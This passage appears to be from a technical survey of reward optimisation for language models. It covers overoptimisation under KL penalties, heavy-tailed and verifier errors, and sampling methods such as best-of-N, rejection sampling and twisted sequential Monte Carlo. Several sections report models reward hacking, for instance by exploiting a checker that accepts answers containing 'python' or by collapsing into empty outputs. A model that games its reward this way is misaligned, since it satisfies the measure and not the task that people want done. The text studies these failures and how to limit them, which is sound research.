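Independent Gaussian noise in the reward cannot explain the decline in true quality. If true quality is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise, half of any increase in the measured reward is real on average. True quality then rises more slowly than the measured reward but never falls. A decline requires more structured errors, such as a high score for one particular kind of bad answer.

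Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements serve as the gold reward. How the amount of preference data affects the problem is less well understood. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law.

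### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. If the reference model's rewards have such a tail, the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β, so the target distribution does not exist and the penalised objective has no maximum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL. Suppose that rewards above t occur with probability 1/t³ under the reference model. A model that moves 1% of its probability to outputs with rewards above 1,000 adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL of only about 0.15 nats. Moving one part in 100,000 to rewards above a million also adds at least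 10, with a KL of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so if the extreme rewards come from errors, the true reward hardly changes.

Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues show that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, the target's expected true quality grows without bound as β approaches zero. Without independence, light-tailed errors can still make true reward collapse, as in the table above, where the error belongs to one bad answer and no score exceeds 1.2.

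"Catastrophic Goodhart" also examines the tails of real reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found that a model producing the best one 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This evidence suggests light tails, but the paper cautions that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality and that future reward sources could have heavier tails. Strictly, a model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its scores cannot have a heavy tail. The paper's theorem on heavy tails therefore matters when scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

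### False positives in program-checked rewards

A program that checks outputs can reject a correct one (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Suppose first that it errs at random, accepting correct outputs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The average score is then t for a correct output and f for a wrong one. Only the difference between these averages affects the target, so the target is the error-free one with β replaced by β/(t − f). In the version of the example where C and D are both correct, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 reduce the target's success rate at β = 0.25 from 74% to 46%. If t equals f, the target is the reference model, and if t is less than f, wrong outputs are more probable under the target than under the reference model.

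In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found the same threshold in a simplified model of training without a KL penalty, where if t exceeds f, random errors only slow learning. They confirmed the change of direction at that threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially flipped rewards. But with a fixed KL penalty, the errors also move the optimum. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

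Real checkers tend to repeat their errors; a weak test suite, for example, accepts the same wrong program every time. The target distribution multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Exact optimisation would make these false positives more frequent, but would not favour them over accepted correct answers.

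The experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) fits this prediction, although it used no KL penalty. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests (about three per task) or a replacement set (about a hundred). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out tasks, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the one trained with the replacement set, and the upper bound on this gap was 0.75. The share of false positives did not grow after the first steps. About 48% of the rewarded false positives were definitely wrong programs; the rest included cases where the stricter tests were at fault. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

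Other errors have effects far larger than the target distribution implies. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in the checker for a simple task. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker which wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced first-attempt accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Accuracy was 64.3% with a rule that accepted answers opening with "Certainly", and the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The exact target could produce the 0.6% accuracy only if wrong answers containing "python" already outnumbered correct ones by more than a hundred to one.

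The gap probably arises because one set of parameters serves every prompt, so a trick that works on many prompts is reinforced by all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this by varying how many of 64 prompts have the same wrong answer accepted by the checker, while holding the false-positive rate fixed. It finds that sharing a wrong answer across prompts can either suppress or amplify exploitation. A checker's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its errors do.

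Wrong answer keys also do harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on incorrect labels, and its accuracy was 8–10% lower than with clean data. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely incorrect labels, but Zhu and Kang rechecked the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. They removed those labels before training. The remaining labels were wrong answers that a model had generated, and the trained model earned more reward from them than from clean labels. This is consistent with the target's formula, which raises the probability of a rewarded mistake most when the reference model already makes it often.

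### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to correct the reward. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. This audit takes little compute, and its results predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, it needs a stricter check to compare against, and it can miss an exploit that only the trained model produces. A better checker reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares a weak and a strong language model as judges of medical and scientific answers.

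If the errors are random and their rates are known, the reward can be corrected. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward with (reward − f)/(t − f), whose average is the true reward. For the exact target, this is equivalent to lowering β to β(t − f), so it cannot change which outputs the target favours. It also makes the training signal noisier when t − f is small. A second correction needs only the false-negative rate. Combined with a language model that rechecks rejected answers, it raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.6% to 33.7%. Zhu and Kang found that such corrections barely helped against wrong answer keys, where the error rate differs from question to question.

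A larger β limits the damage from any error but also limits real improvement. In the table, β = 1 holds D at 3% but leaves true reward at 0.25, less than half of the best value. Finding the β that gives the best value requires some measure of true reward, which the developer lacks.

Bounding the rewards guarantees that the target distribution exists and limits the effect of any one score. Capping D's score at 1 reduces its probability at β = 0.25 from 20% to 10%, and its probability never exceeds 20%, however small β gets. But the cap also removes real differences among the best answers. Replacing rewards with ranks, as in the quantile method of Matrenok and colleagues, also limits the effect of an extreme score, but leaves an overrated answer at the top of the ranking.

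Another option is to train several reward models and mark down outputs on which they disagree. Hahami and colleagues derive the pessimistic score

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over the models' scores. When β is large this is the mean score, and as β approaches zero it becomes the lowest one. For Gaussian uncertainty it equals μ − σ²/(2β), and for a single noisy score this subtraction exactly cancels the inflation derived earlier.

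Suppose that five reward models agree on A, B and C, but three score D at 1 and two at 0. At β = 0.25 the choice of rule makes a large difference to D:

| How the five scores are combined | Effective score of D | Target probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging after the exponential | 0.88 | 6.5% |
| Averaging before the exponential | 0.60 | 2.3% |
| Pessimistic formula | 0.22 | 0.5% |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.2% |

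The developer has to train and run five models, and five scores give a poor estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about 71%. Pessimism also lowers the scores of good answers that merely look unusual. If all five models make the same mistake, they agree on D and the method does nothing. Hahami and colleagues therefore stress that the disagreement must track real uncertainty.

### A chi-squared penalty

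Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, leave the reward alone and change the penalty. A reward model learns mostly from outputs that the reference model produces often, so its accuracy on rare outputs is doubtful. If e(y) is its error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(C_π × E_ref[e²]), where C_π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

C_π thus measures how far accuracy carries over from the reference model's outputs to the trained model's. It equals the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scale. It is the same kind of average as in the variance criterion for sample sizes, so it can be very large even when KL is moderate.

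Their penalty adds the chi-squared divergence to KL. At the optimum, the ratio z = π/π_ref for each output satisfies

β(z + log z) = r − c

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. For rewards between 0 and R, z is at most of the order of 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 this is 11, against about 22,000 under KL alone.

When D scores 1.2 and β = 0.05, the combined penalty gives B 46%, C 40% and D 14%. The true reward is 0.63, compared with 0.07 for KL alone at the same β and 0.54 for KL alone at its best β. The penalty helps because D, the overrated answer, is rare under the reference model. It would limit the probability of a rare correct answer just as strongly. A small enough β would still move nearly all the probability to D.

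The training method is a one-line change to direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It replaces log z in the loss with z + log z. Huang and colleagues prove that the trained model competes with any model whose outputs the reference model covers well. The shortfall shrinks like √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is C_π for the model being compared. The proof assumes that preferences follow a standard statistical model and that the network can represent the optimum. The best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and the researchers say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

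### Whether imperfect optimisation protects the model

If reward errors make the target distribution bad, falling short of it may give a better model. With the target in the last row of the table, the result would be better if training stopped when D had 20% of the probability than if it continued to 93%. Poor exploration can also help. A run with 100,000 rollouts will probably never find an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million outputs, even if the target gives that exploit most of the probability. Kwa and colleagues argue that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked so far, and that the outcome also depends on the dynamics of training.

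This protection is unreliable, because more computation or a better optimiser removes it. It also hides rare correct answers as effectively as rare exploits. Training sometimes ends up somewhere worse than the target, as in the "python" experiment. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which five of ten training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty outputs, which became fixed within about 170 steps. Stopping early works only if the developer can tell when to stop, and the measured reward does not show this. In the table, it rises from 0.77 to 1.19 while the true reward falls from 0.52 to 0.07.

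## Sampling complete outputs without training

Without changing the reference model, a developer can approximate the target by drawing complete outputs from the model, scoring them with the reward, and using the scores to choose which to return. This works even when the model's parameters are private, and the developer can change the reward or β without retraining. However, the developer must generate many outputs for every prompt, whereas training requires most of its computation only once.

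### Rejection sampling

The simplest procedure draws an output y from the reference model and accepts it with probability

exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward that any output can receive. After a rejection it draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting y is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) times exp(−r_max/β). The last factor is the same for every output, so the accepted outputs are exact samples from the target. They are also independent of one another, and the procedure never uses Z.

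In the four-answer example, the sampler always accepts C and D, but accepts B 13.5% of the time and A 1.8% of the time. Overall it accepts 9.7% of draws, which is Z exp(−r_max/β), so one exact sample takes about ten draws on average. A 99% chance of at least one acceptance requires 46 draws.

Rejection sampling takes exp(r_max/β)/Z draws on average. When the lowest reward is 0, Z is at least 1, so the average is at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives exp(R/β) as the minimum number of draws, but it is the worst case, which would be 55 draws for the example. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small β, rejection sampling amounts to drawing until something passes, so a prompt with a 1% success rate takes about 100 draws on average at β = 0.1, although exp(R/β) is 22,000.

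A low acceptance rate is easy to notice because the sampler runs for a long time without accepting anything, but a wrong r_max is harder to notice. Setting r_max to 2 in the example keeps the samples exact but cuts the acceptance rate to 0.18%. Setting it to 0.5 makes the sampler accept B as readily as C and D, so it returns B 63% of the time and C or D only 13% of the time. A draw with a reward above r_max would show that r_max is too low, but such draws may be rare. If rewards have no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no valid r_max exists.

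### Accepting some error for speed

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, turn this error into something a developer can control. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, can draw from any model q that assigns computable probabilities to its outputs. Each output has the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / q(y|x)

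and the sampler accepts it with probability min(1, w(y)/M), where M is a cap that the developer chooses. If no weight exceeds M, this is ordinary rejection sampling. Otherwise the outputs above the cap appear too rarely.

They measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They prove that this error is at most the total probability that the target assigns to outputs whose weights exceed M. In the example, wrongly setting r_max to 0.5 caps the weights at exp(2) and raises the acceptance rate to 39%. The total variation distance from the target is then 0.39, and the bound is 0.52.

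Choosing a better q raises the acceptance rate without adding error. If q drew the four answers with equal probability, exact rejection sampling would accept 60% of samples, compared with 9.7% when q is the reference model. For real text, q could be the reference model with a more helpful prompt, or a model already trained to approximate the target.

One experiment started with GPT-2, a small language model, which had learned to write biographies. Of these, 1.8% were about scientists and 7.5% were about women. Eikema and colleagues wanted every biography to be about a scientist, and half to be about women, while changing the model as little as possible. This gives a target of the same exponential form. They used a model that Khalifa and colleagues (2021) had trained towards this target as q.

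| Sampler | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model q alone | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Accepting one draw in ten | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Accepting one draw in a thousand | 99.8% | 49.5% |

At an acceptance rate of one in ten, the total variation distance was still 0.27. Eikema and colleagues estimated this distance from a million draws of q. Being able to estimate the error is an advantage over methods that give no measure of it, but these estimates, like those of Z, can look reliable even when the draws have missed important outputs.

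### Importance resampling

Rejection sampling discards most draws. Importance resampling instead draws a batch of n outputs, gives each the weight wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β), and returns output i with probability wᵢ/Σⱼwⱼ. The normalizing constant Z cancels in this ratio, and the method doesn't need the maximum reward r_max.

Unequal weights make a batch less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

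n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and falls to about 1 when a single output has nearly all the weight. In the four-answer example, it approaches 17% of the number of draws as the batch grows, so 1,000 draws estimate an average under the target about as accurately as 170 exact samples. Rejection sampling would keep only 97 of the 1,000 draws. The 17% is the reciprocal of 5.9, the value the variance criterion gave for this example.

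Unlike rejection sampling, resampling is biased for any finite batch. With one draw, it returns the reference model's output. The target gives the two reward-1 answers, C and D, 52% of the probability, but resampling returns them 16% of the time from batches of 4, 36% from batches of 16 and 49% from batches of 100. The main reason for the shortfall at 16 is that 44% of those batches contain neither C nor D, so resampling cannot return either.

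A low effective sample size is a warning, but a batch with a high one can still represent the target poorly. For example, a batch of twelve A's and four B's has an effective sample size of 7.5. Replacing one A with a C lowers this to 2.8, even though the new batch represents the target much better. Comparing batches of different sizes also helps, because answers that keep improving as the batch size grows indicate that the bias is still large.

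For questions with a short final answer, the developer can use weighted majority voting, a common method that adds up the weights of the sampled outputs giving each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Faria and Smith (2025) point out in *Sample, Don't Search* that this is importance sampling from the KL target. Given enough draws, it returns the most probable answer under the target.

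### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. It is probably the most widely used of these methods, and it has no β. The next table compares it with the target in the four-answer example, where best-of-N breaks ties at random.

| Answer | Target at β = 0.25 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.3% | 24.0% | 0.3% |
| B | 35.0% | 57.4% | 43.7% |
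| C | 41.4% | 14.8% | 44.8% |
| D | 10.3% | 3.7% | 11.2% |

Best of 4 returns a reward-1 answer 19% of the time and best of 16 does so 56% of the time, close to the target's 52%. But best of 16 returns B too often and almost never returns A, because all sixteen samples would have to be A. No value of N reproduces the target. Best-of-N reaches its highest value of the penalised objective, 0.384, at N = 14, compared with 0.416 for the target.

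The best-of-N distribution differs in shape from the target because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) emphasise this in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, where they derive the exact best-of-N distribution to train a model to imitate it. If B's reward rose from 0.5 to 0.9, best of 16 would still return B 44% of the time, while the target's probability of B would rise from 35% to 73%. Using only the order is useful when the scale of a reward means little, but harmful when the size of a difference matters.

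The KL from the reference model has a simple formula when rewards never tie and each output is individually very unlikely. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score below the returned one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density N u^(N−1), under which log u averages −1/N, so

KL = log N + (N − 1) E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

When some outputs tie or are individually likely, the formula is only an upper bound, because the text alone no longer determines u. In the example, it gives 1.84 nats for N = 16, but the true value is 1.58. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, while the true value can't exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats, which corresponds to answering only C and D. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows the same levelling off in other examples and proposes a tighter bound. Papers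 that plot reward against this formula can therefore overstate how far best-of-N moves from the original model, particularly for prompts with few plausible answers.

For normally distributed rewards, Faria and Smith derive an approximate correspondence between N and β. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, best of 16 resembles the target at β = 0.62, best of 1,024 the target at 0.32, and best of a million the target at 0.21. The resemblance is loose, because the target's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 at every β, whereas those from best of 1,024 have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Still, the correspondence shows why drawing more samples moves best-of-N towards ever higher rewards instead of bringing it closer to a fixed target, as it does with importance resampling.

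### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward

This movement matters when the reward contains errors. In the earlier case where D scores 1.2 but has a true reward of 0, best-of-N returns D whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The average true reward peaks at 0.64 for N = 23 and falls to 0.05 by N = 300. This peak is higher than the 0.54 that the KL target reaches at its best β, because best-of-N cannot raise any output's probability by more than a factor of N, however much the reward model overrates it.

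Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this rise and fall. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's outputs, and compare best-of-N with any model π of the developer's choice. Let C be the coverage figure C_π from the discussion of the chi-squared penalty, which is large when π favours outputs that the reference model rarely produces. For large enough N, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

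R C log(R/ε)/N + √(N ε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as π's. The second comes from the factor-of-N limit, which keeps best-of-N's own coverage figure to at most N. The inequality behind the chi-squared penalty therefore bounds best-of-N's average reward error by √(N ε²). With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and without the constant and the logarithm, the bound reaches its minimum of about 0.19 when N is roughly 160. At N = 10,000 the bound is about 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

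Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which the shortfall grows like √(N ε²), which shows that best-of-N can actually deteriorate as N increases. The upper bound alone would not show this. On other problems, no choice of N brings the shortfall below about ε^(2/3), although the best possible algorithm gets it down to the order of ε. If no single output is much more probable under π than under the reference model, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible result. In practice, the right N is hard to choose because it depends on C and ε, which differ between prompts and which the developer does not know.

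In their experiments, the small model Phi-3-Mini answered grade-school mathematics problems with N = 8,192. Choosing answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered its accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%.

Huang and colleagues propose using rejection sampling to draw from a target with a chi-squared penalty. This takes on the order of R/β draws, up to logarithmic factors, because the penalty keeps the weights small. Their method raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weaker reward model, which is within the margin of error, and by 12.4% with the stronger one. It protected against a bad reward model but gained nothing with a good one. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since Huang and colleagues tuned its β but held N fixed for best-of-N.

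### Regenerating the end of an output

Markov chain methods repeatedly propose changes to a current output, unlike the methods so far, which generate each output from scratch. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that makes the outputs follow the target distribution in the long run.

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, takes each step as follows. Let y be the current output, with |y| tokens. The sampler picks a position i uniformly among them, keeps everything before i, and lets the reference model write a new ending, which gives a proposal y'. The general rule accepts y' with probability min(1, A), where

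A = [π*(y'|x) / π*(y|x)] × [q(y|y') / q(y'|y)]

and q(y'|y) is the probability of choosing position i and then writing the new ending. Both target probabilities have the same Z in the denominator, so it cancels, leaving

π*(y'|x) / π*(y|x) = [π_ref(y'|x) / π_ref(y|x)] × exp((r(x,y') − r(x,y))/β)

The two outputs share their beginning, so the ratio of their reference probabilities is just the probability of the new ending divided by that of the old one. The ratio of the proposals contains the same two probabilities the other way up, together with the chances 1/|y'| and 1/|y| of choosing position i. Everything cancels except

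A = exp((r(x,y') − r(x,y))/β) × |y|/|y'|

The sampler therefore needs only the rewards and the lengths, not the model's probabilities, so it can run through an interface that returns just text. In the four-answer example, if the answers are equally long, the sampler accepts a proposed move from C to A with probability 1.8% and always accepts a move to a better answer.

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on an 8-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 3, with a general-purpose reward model. Each method produced 1,024 outputs per question. Every method except best-of-N then chose the most common answer or, for open-ended tasks, the output most similar to the others. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500), accuracy on instruction following (IFEval), and average accuracy over five benchmarks.

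| Method | MATH500 | IFEval | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6% | 59.3% | 53.5% |
| Plain majority vote | 49.4% | 72.6% | 62.3% |
| Weighted majority vote | 53.0% | 49.5% | 59.2% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| Majority vote from a preference-trained model | 55.8% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

The weighted vote and QAlign approximate the same kind of target, so with the same β and unlimited outputs they would agree. Their 26-point difference on IFEval suggests that at least one of them was still far from its target after 1,024 outputs. The preference-trained model in the last row narrowly beat QAlign on three of the five benchmarks, but QAlign had a higher average because of its results on MATH500 and a test of truthfulness.

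Faria and Smith adjusted β until the chain accepted about half of its proposals. This is a sensible way to keep the sampler moving, since a chain that rejects nearly everything is useless. But β also determines the target distribution, so they chose the target to suit the sampler. If a developer wants a much smaller β for other reasons, the chain may stop moving.

### Slow mixing

A chain converges to the target only in the long run, which can take a very large number of steps when good outputs have little text in common. Suppose a problem can be solved by two methods, the first 10 tokens of a 1,000-token answer determine which one it uses, and a fresh attempt with either method succeeds 1% of the time. A chain that has found one solution reaches the other only if it picks one of the first 10 positions (1%), switches method (say 50%) and then succeeds (1%), which happens about once in 20,000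 steps. A run of 1,024 steps would most likely contain only the method it started with, even if the target gives the two equal probability.

A Markov chain can look normal even when it has not converged. Changes near the end of the answer often leave it correct, so the acceptance rate is healthy and the reward is high and steady. Eikema and colleagues regard the lack of practical convergence tests as a serious risk of Markov chain methods. Starting several chains from independent outputs helps, because persistent disagreement between them shows that they have not converged. However, the chains may also agree because they have all missed the same rare answer.

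Rejection sampling would be better for this problem, because it produces a solution about every 100 draws and favours neither method. Chains work better when partial progress raises the reward, because the sampler can then keep a good beginning and repair what follows. But a chain's steps must run one after another, and its successive outputs share text, so 1,024 outputs from a chain contain less information than 1,024 independent samples from the same distribution.

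### Sharpening a model without a reward

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar chain to sample from a different target, the power distribution, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α with α greater than 1 and involves no external reward. This is the KL target for the reward log π_ref(y|x) with β = 1/(α − 1), so it favours outputs that are already likely under the model. At the paper's preferred α = 4, the power distribution would assign 98.4% of the probability to the wrong answer A in the four-answer example, so the method can only help where likely answers tend to be right.

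The power distribution also differs from low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises at every step. Suppose one text has probability 0.4 and starts with the token *a*, and two others have probability 0.3 each and start with *b*. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling produces *a* first 16% of the time, because *b* is more probable as a first token. Sampling from the power distribution produces *a* first 61% of the time, because *a* begins the most likely text.

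Karan and Du build the output in blocks of 192 tokens and take ten Metropolis–Hastings steps after adding each block, so that the chain never has to start from a long, poor text. They compare the results with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on mathematics problems. For the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the accuracies were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
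|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500, and power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling to add the rest. Karan and Du also report that power sampling beat GRPO by 59.8 points on HumanEval with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. Power sampling raised that model's score by 51.9 points, while GRPO lowered it from 21.3% to 13.4%. When a problem counted as solved if any of several samples was right, power sampling kept improving with more samples after GRPO had levelled off.

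Later work has made the sampling faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the original model mainly at a few clustered positions where the next token is very uncertain, so choosing positions uniformly wastes most steps. Concentrating on these positions made sampling up to 12.6 times faster, with the best or equal-best accuracy in five of nine comparisons. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports speedups of 7 to 40 times from sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial outputs in parallel.

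Faster sampling does not help when the target distribution is poor. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's chain to a 4-billion-parameter model on 90 problems from the 2022–2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. It scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below the 11.1% from always choosing the most likely next token. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. A likely explanation is that a language model gives each further repetition of a phrase a high probability, so a target that favours outputs only for their probability also favours repetitive text.

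## Steering generation one token at a time

Selecting among complete outputs wastes computation because the reward is computed only after the last token, so a model that makes a mistake in the first line of a solution still writes the rest. The alternative is to steer each token as the model writes. This requires a guide, a function that predicts from a partial output how well its continuations will score. With a perfect guide, a single pass produces an exact sample from the target distribution. Real guides have errors, and most research in this area studies how those errors affect the output over hundreds of tokens.

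### The soft value recursion

The perfect guide is W(s), the average of exp(r/β) over continuations of s that fixes the target's next-token probabilities. It equals Z for the empty text and exp(r(x,y)/β) for a finished output y. In between, one can average over the next token last:

W(s) = Σₐ π_ref(a|x,s) W(sa)

In terms of the soft value V(s) = β log W(s), this becomes

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|x,s) exp(V(sa)/β)

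The Bellman equation in reinforcement learning is a similar rule that computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Here V(s) is close to the plain average of the next soft values when β is large, and close to the largest of them when β is near zero.

The target's next-token probabilities, given earlier in terms of W, are then

π*(a|x,s) = π_ref(a|x,s) exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

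The recursion ensures that the next-token probabilities sum to one. Multiplying them along a complete output y cancels every intermediate soft value, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The product is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z, the target probability of y, so the factorisation is exact.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the amount of computation needed to sample this way depends on how well the reference model covers single tokens, not whole outputs. Foster and colleagues found the same advantage for step-by-step exploration.

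### Why average reward is the wrong guide

Many guides predict the average reward of the continuations instead of the soft value. The difference shows up in the earlier version of the four-answer example where answers share first tokens. Each answer has two tokens. A and C start with the same token, now called a, and B and D start with another, b.

| First token | Reference probability | Average reward | Soft value | Probability with exact guidance | Probability with average reward as guide |
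|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.74 | 0.054 | 0.340 | 0.546 | 0.307 |
| b | 0.26 | 0.519 | 0.555 | 0.454 | 0.693 |

The last column comes from multiplying each reference probability by exp(average reward/β) and normalising. After a, the model nearly always continues to A, with reward 0, and reaches C only 5.4% of the time. C still contributes about three quarters of W(a), which is 3.90, because its factor is 54.6. Averaging the rewards first reduces C's contribution to 0.054, so exp(average reward/β) is only 1.24. After b, most continuations end at B with reward 0.5, so the average is close to the soft value.

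By Jensen's inequality, the average reward never exceeds the soft value. When rewards vary little compared with β, the gap is roughly their variance divided by 2β. The average therefore approximates the soft value reasonably well when β is large, but poorly when success is rare and β is small. The error also persists if the second token is sampled exactly. C ends up with 23% and D with 16%, although they have equal rewards and should keep their 4-to-1 odds.

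Mudgal and colleagues (2023) use learned scores of partial outputs either to pick the highest-scoring candidate or as exponents when sampling. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that neither scheme fits their framework for sampling from the target distribution. Always picking the best candidate fails to sample from the target even when the scores are perfect, because the choice is not random.

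### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao and colleagues accept that the guide will be imperfect and correct for it by writing several outputs in parallel. They call the guide a twist, written ψ(s), and its ideal value is proportional to W(s). Set ψ to 1 for the empty text. The algorithm keeps K partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle s by one token a, drawn from a proposal distribution q(a|x,s). The simplest proposal is the reference model.
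2. Give the extended particle the incremental weight w = [π_ref(a|x,s)/q(a|x,s)] × ψ(sa)/ψ(s).
3. Draw K particles from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Promising partial outputs get copied, and poor ones tend to disappear.

At the last token, exp(r/β) takes the place of ψ(sa), and the algorithm returns one particle with probability proportional to its final weight. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of the normalising constant:

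Ẑ = Πₜ (1/K) Σₖ wₜᵏ

Suppose that K is 4, the twist is exact and the reference model proposes the tokens. If the first tokens are a, a, a and b, each a has a weight of 3.90 and b has a weight of 9.20, so the average is 5.22. Each of the four new particles is then a copy of b with probability 44%, and the most likely outcome is two copies of a and two of b. Suppose the particles finish as A, C, B and B. Their final weights are 0.26, 14.0, 0.80 and 0.80, which average 3.97, so Ẑ is 5.22 × 3.97, or 20.7, while the true Z is 5.277. If they had finished as A, A, B and B, Ẑ would have been 2.8.

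The estimate varies this much despite an exact twist because the reference model still chooses the last token and rarely chooses the one that leads to C. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend putting the twist into the proposal as well:

q(a|x,s) ∝ π_ref(a|x,s) ψ(sa)

This proposal gives the next weight the lowest variance of any proposal. If the twist is exact, every particle has the same weight, and even a single particle gives Ẑ = Z. The last token needs an approximation because the exact proposal would require computing a reward for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues use a learned twist ψ for that token and multiply the final weight by exp(r/β)/ψ to correct it.

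### What a wrong twist does to the estimate

With one particle, the twists cancel because each ψ(s) is in the numerator of one weight and the denominator of the next. The product of the weights is therefore π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β)/q(y|x) for any twist. This is an ordinary importance weight, and its average over outputs from q is Z. With many particles, resampling changes how often each partial output appears, and the average weight in Ẑ corrects exactly for that change. Ẑ is therefore unbiased for any twist, as long as the twist is nonzero on every partial output that can still be completed into an output with positive probability under the target.

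The variance does depend on the twist. Take one particle, a twist-induced proposal and an exact second token, so that only the first token can go wrong:

| Guide for the first token | Probability of a | Estimate of Z after a | Estimate of Z after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value | 0.546 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Average reward | 0.307 | 9.40 | 3.45 |
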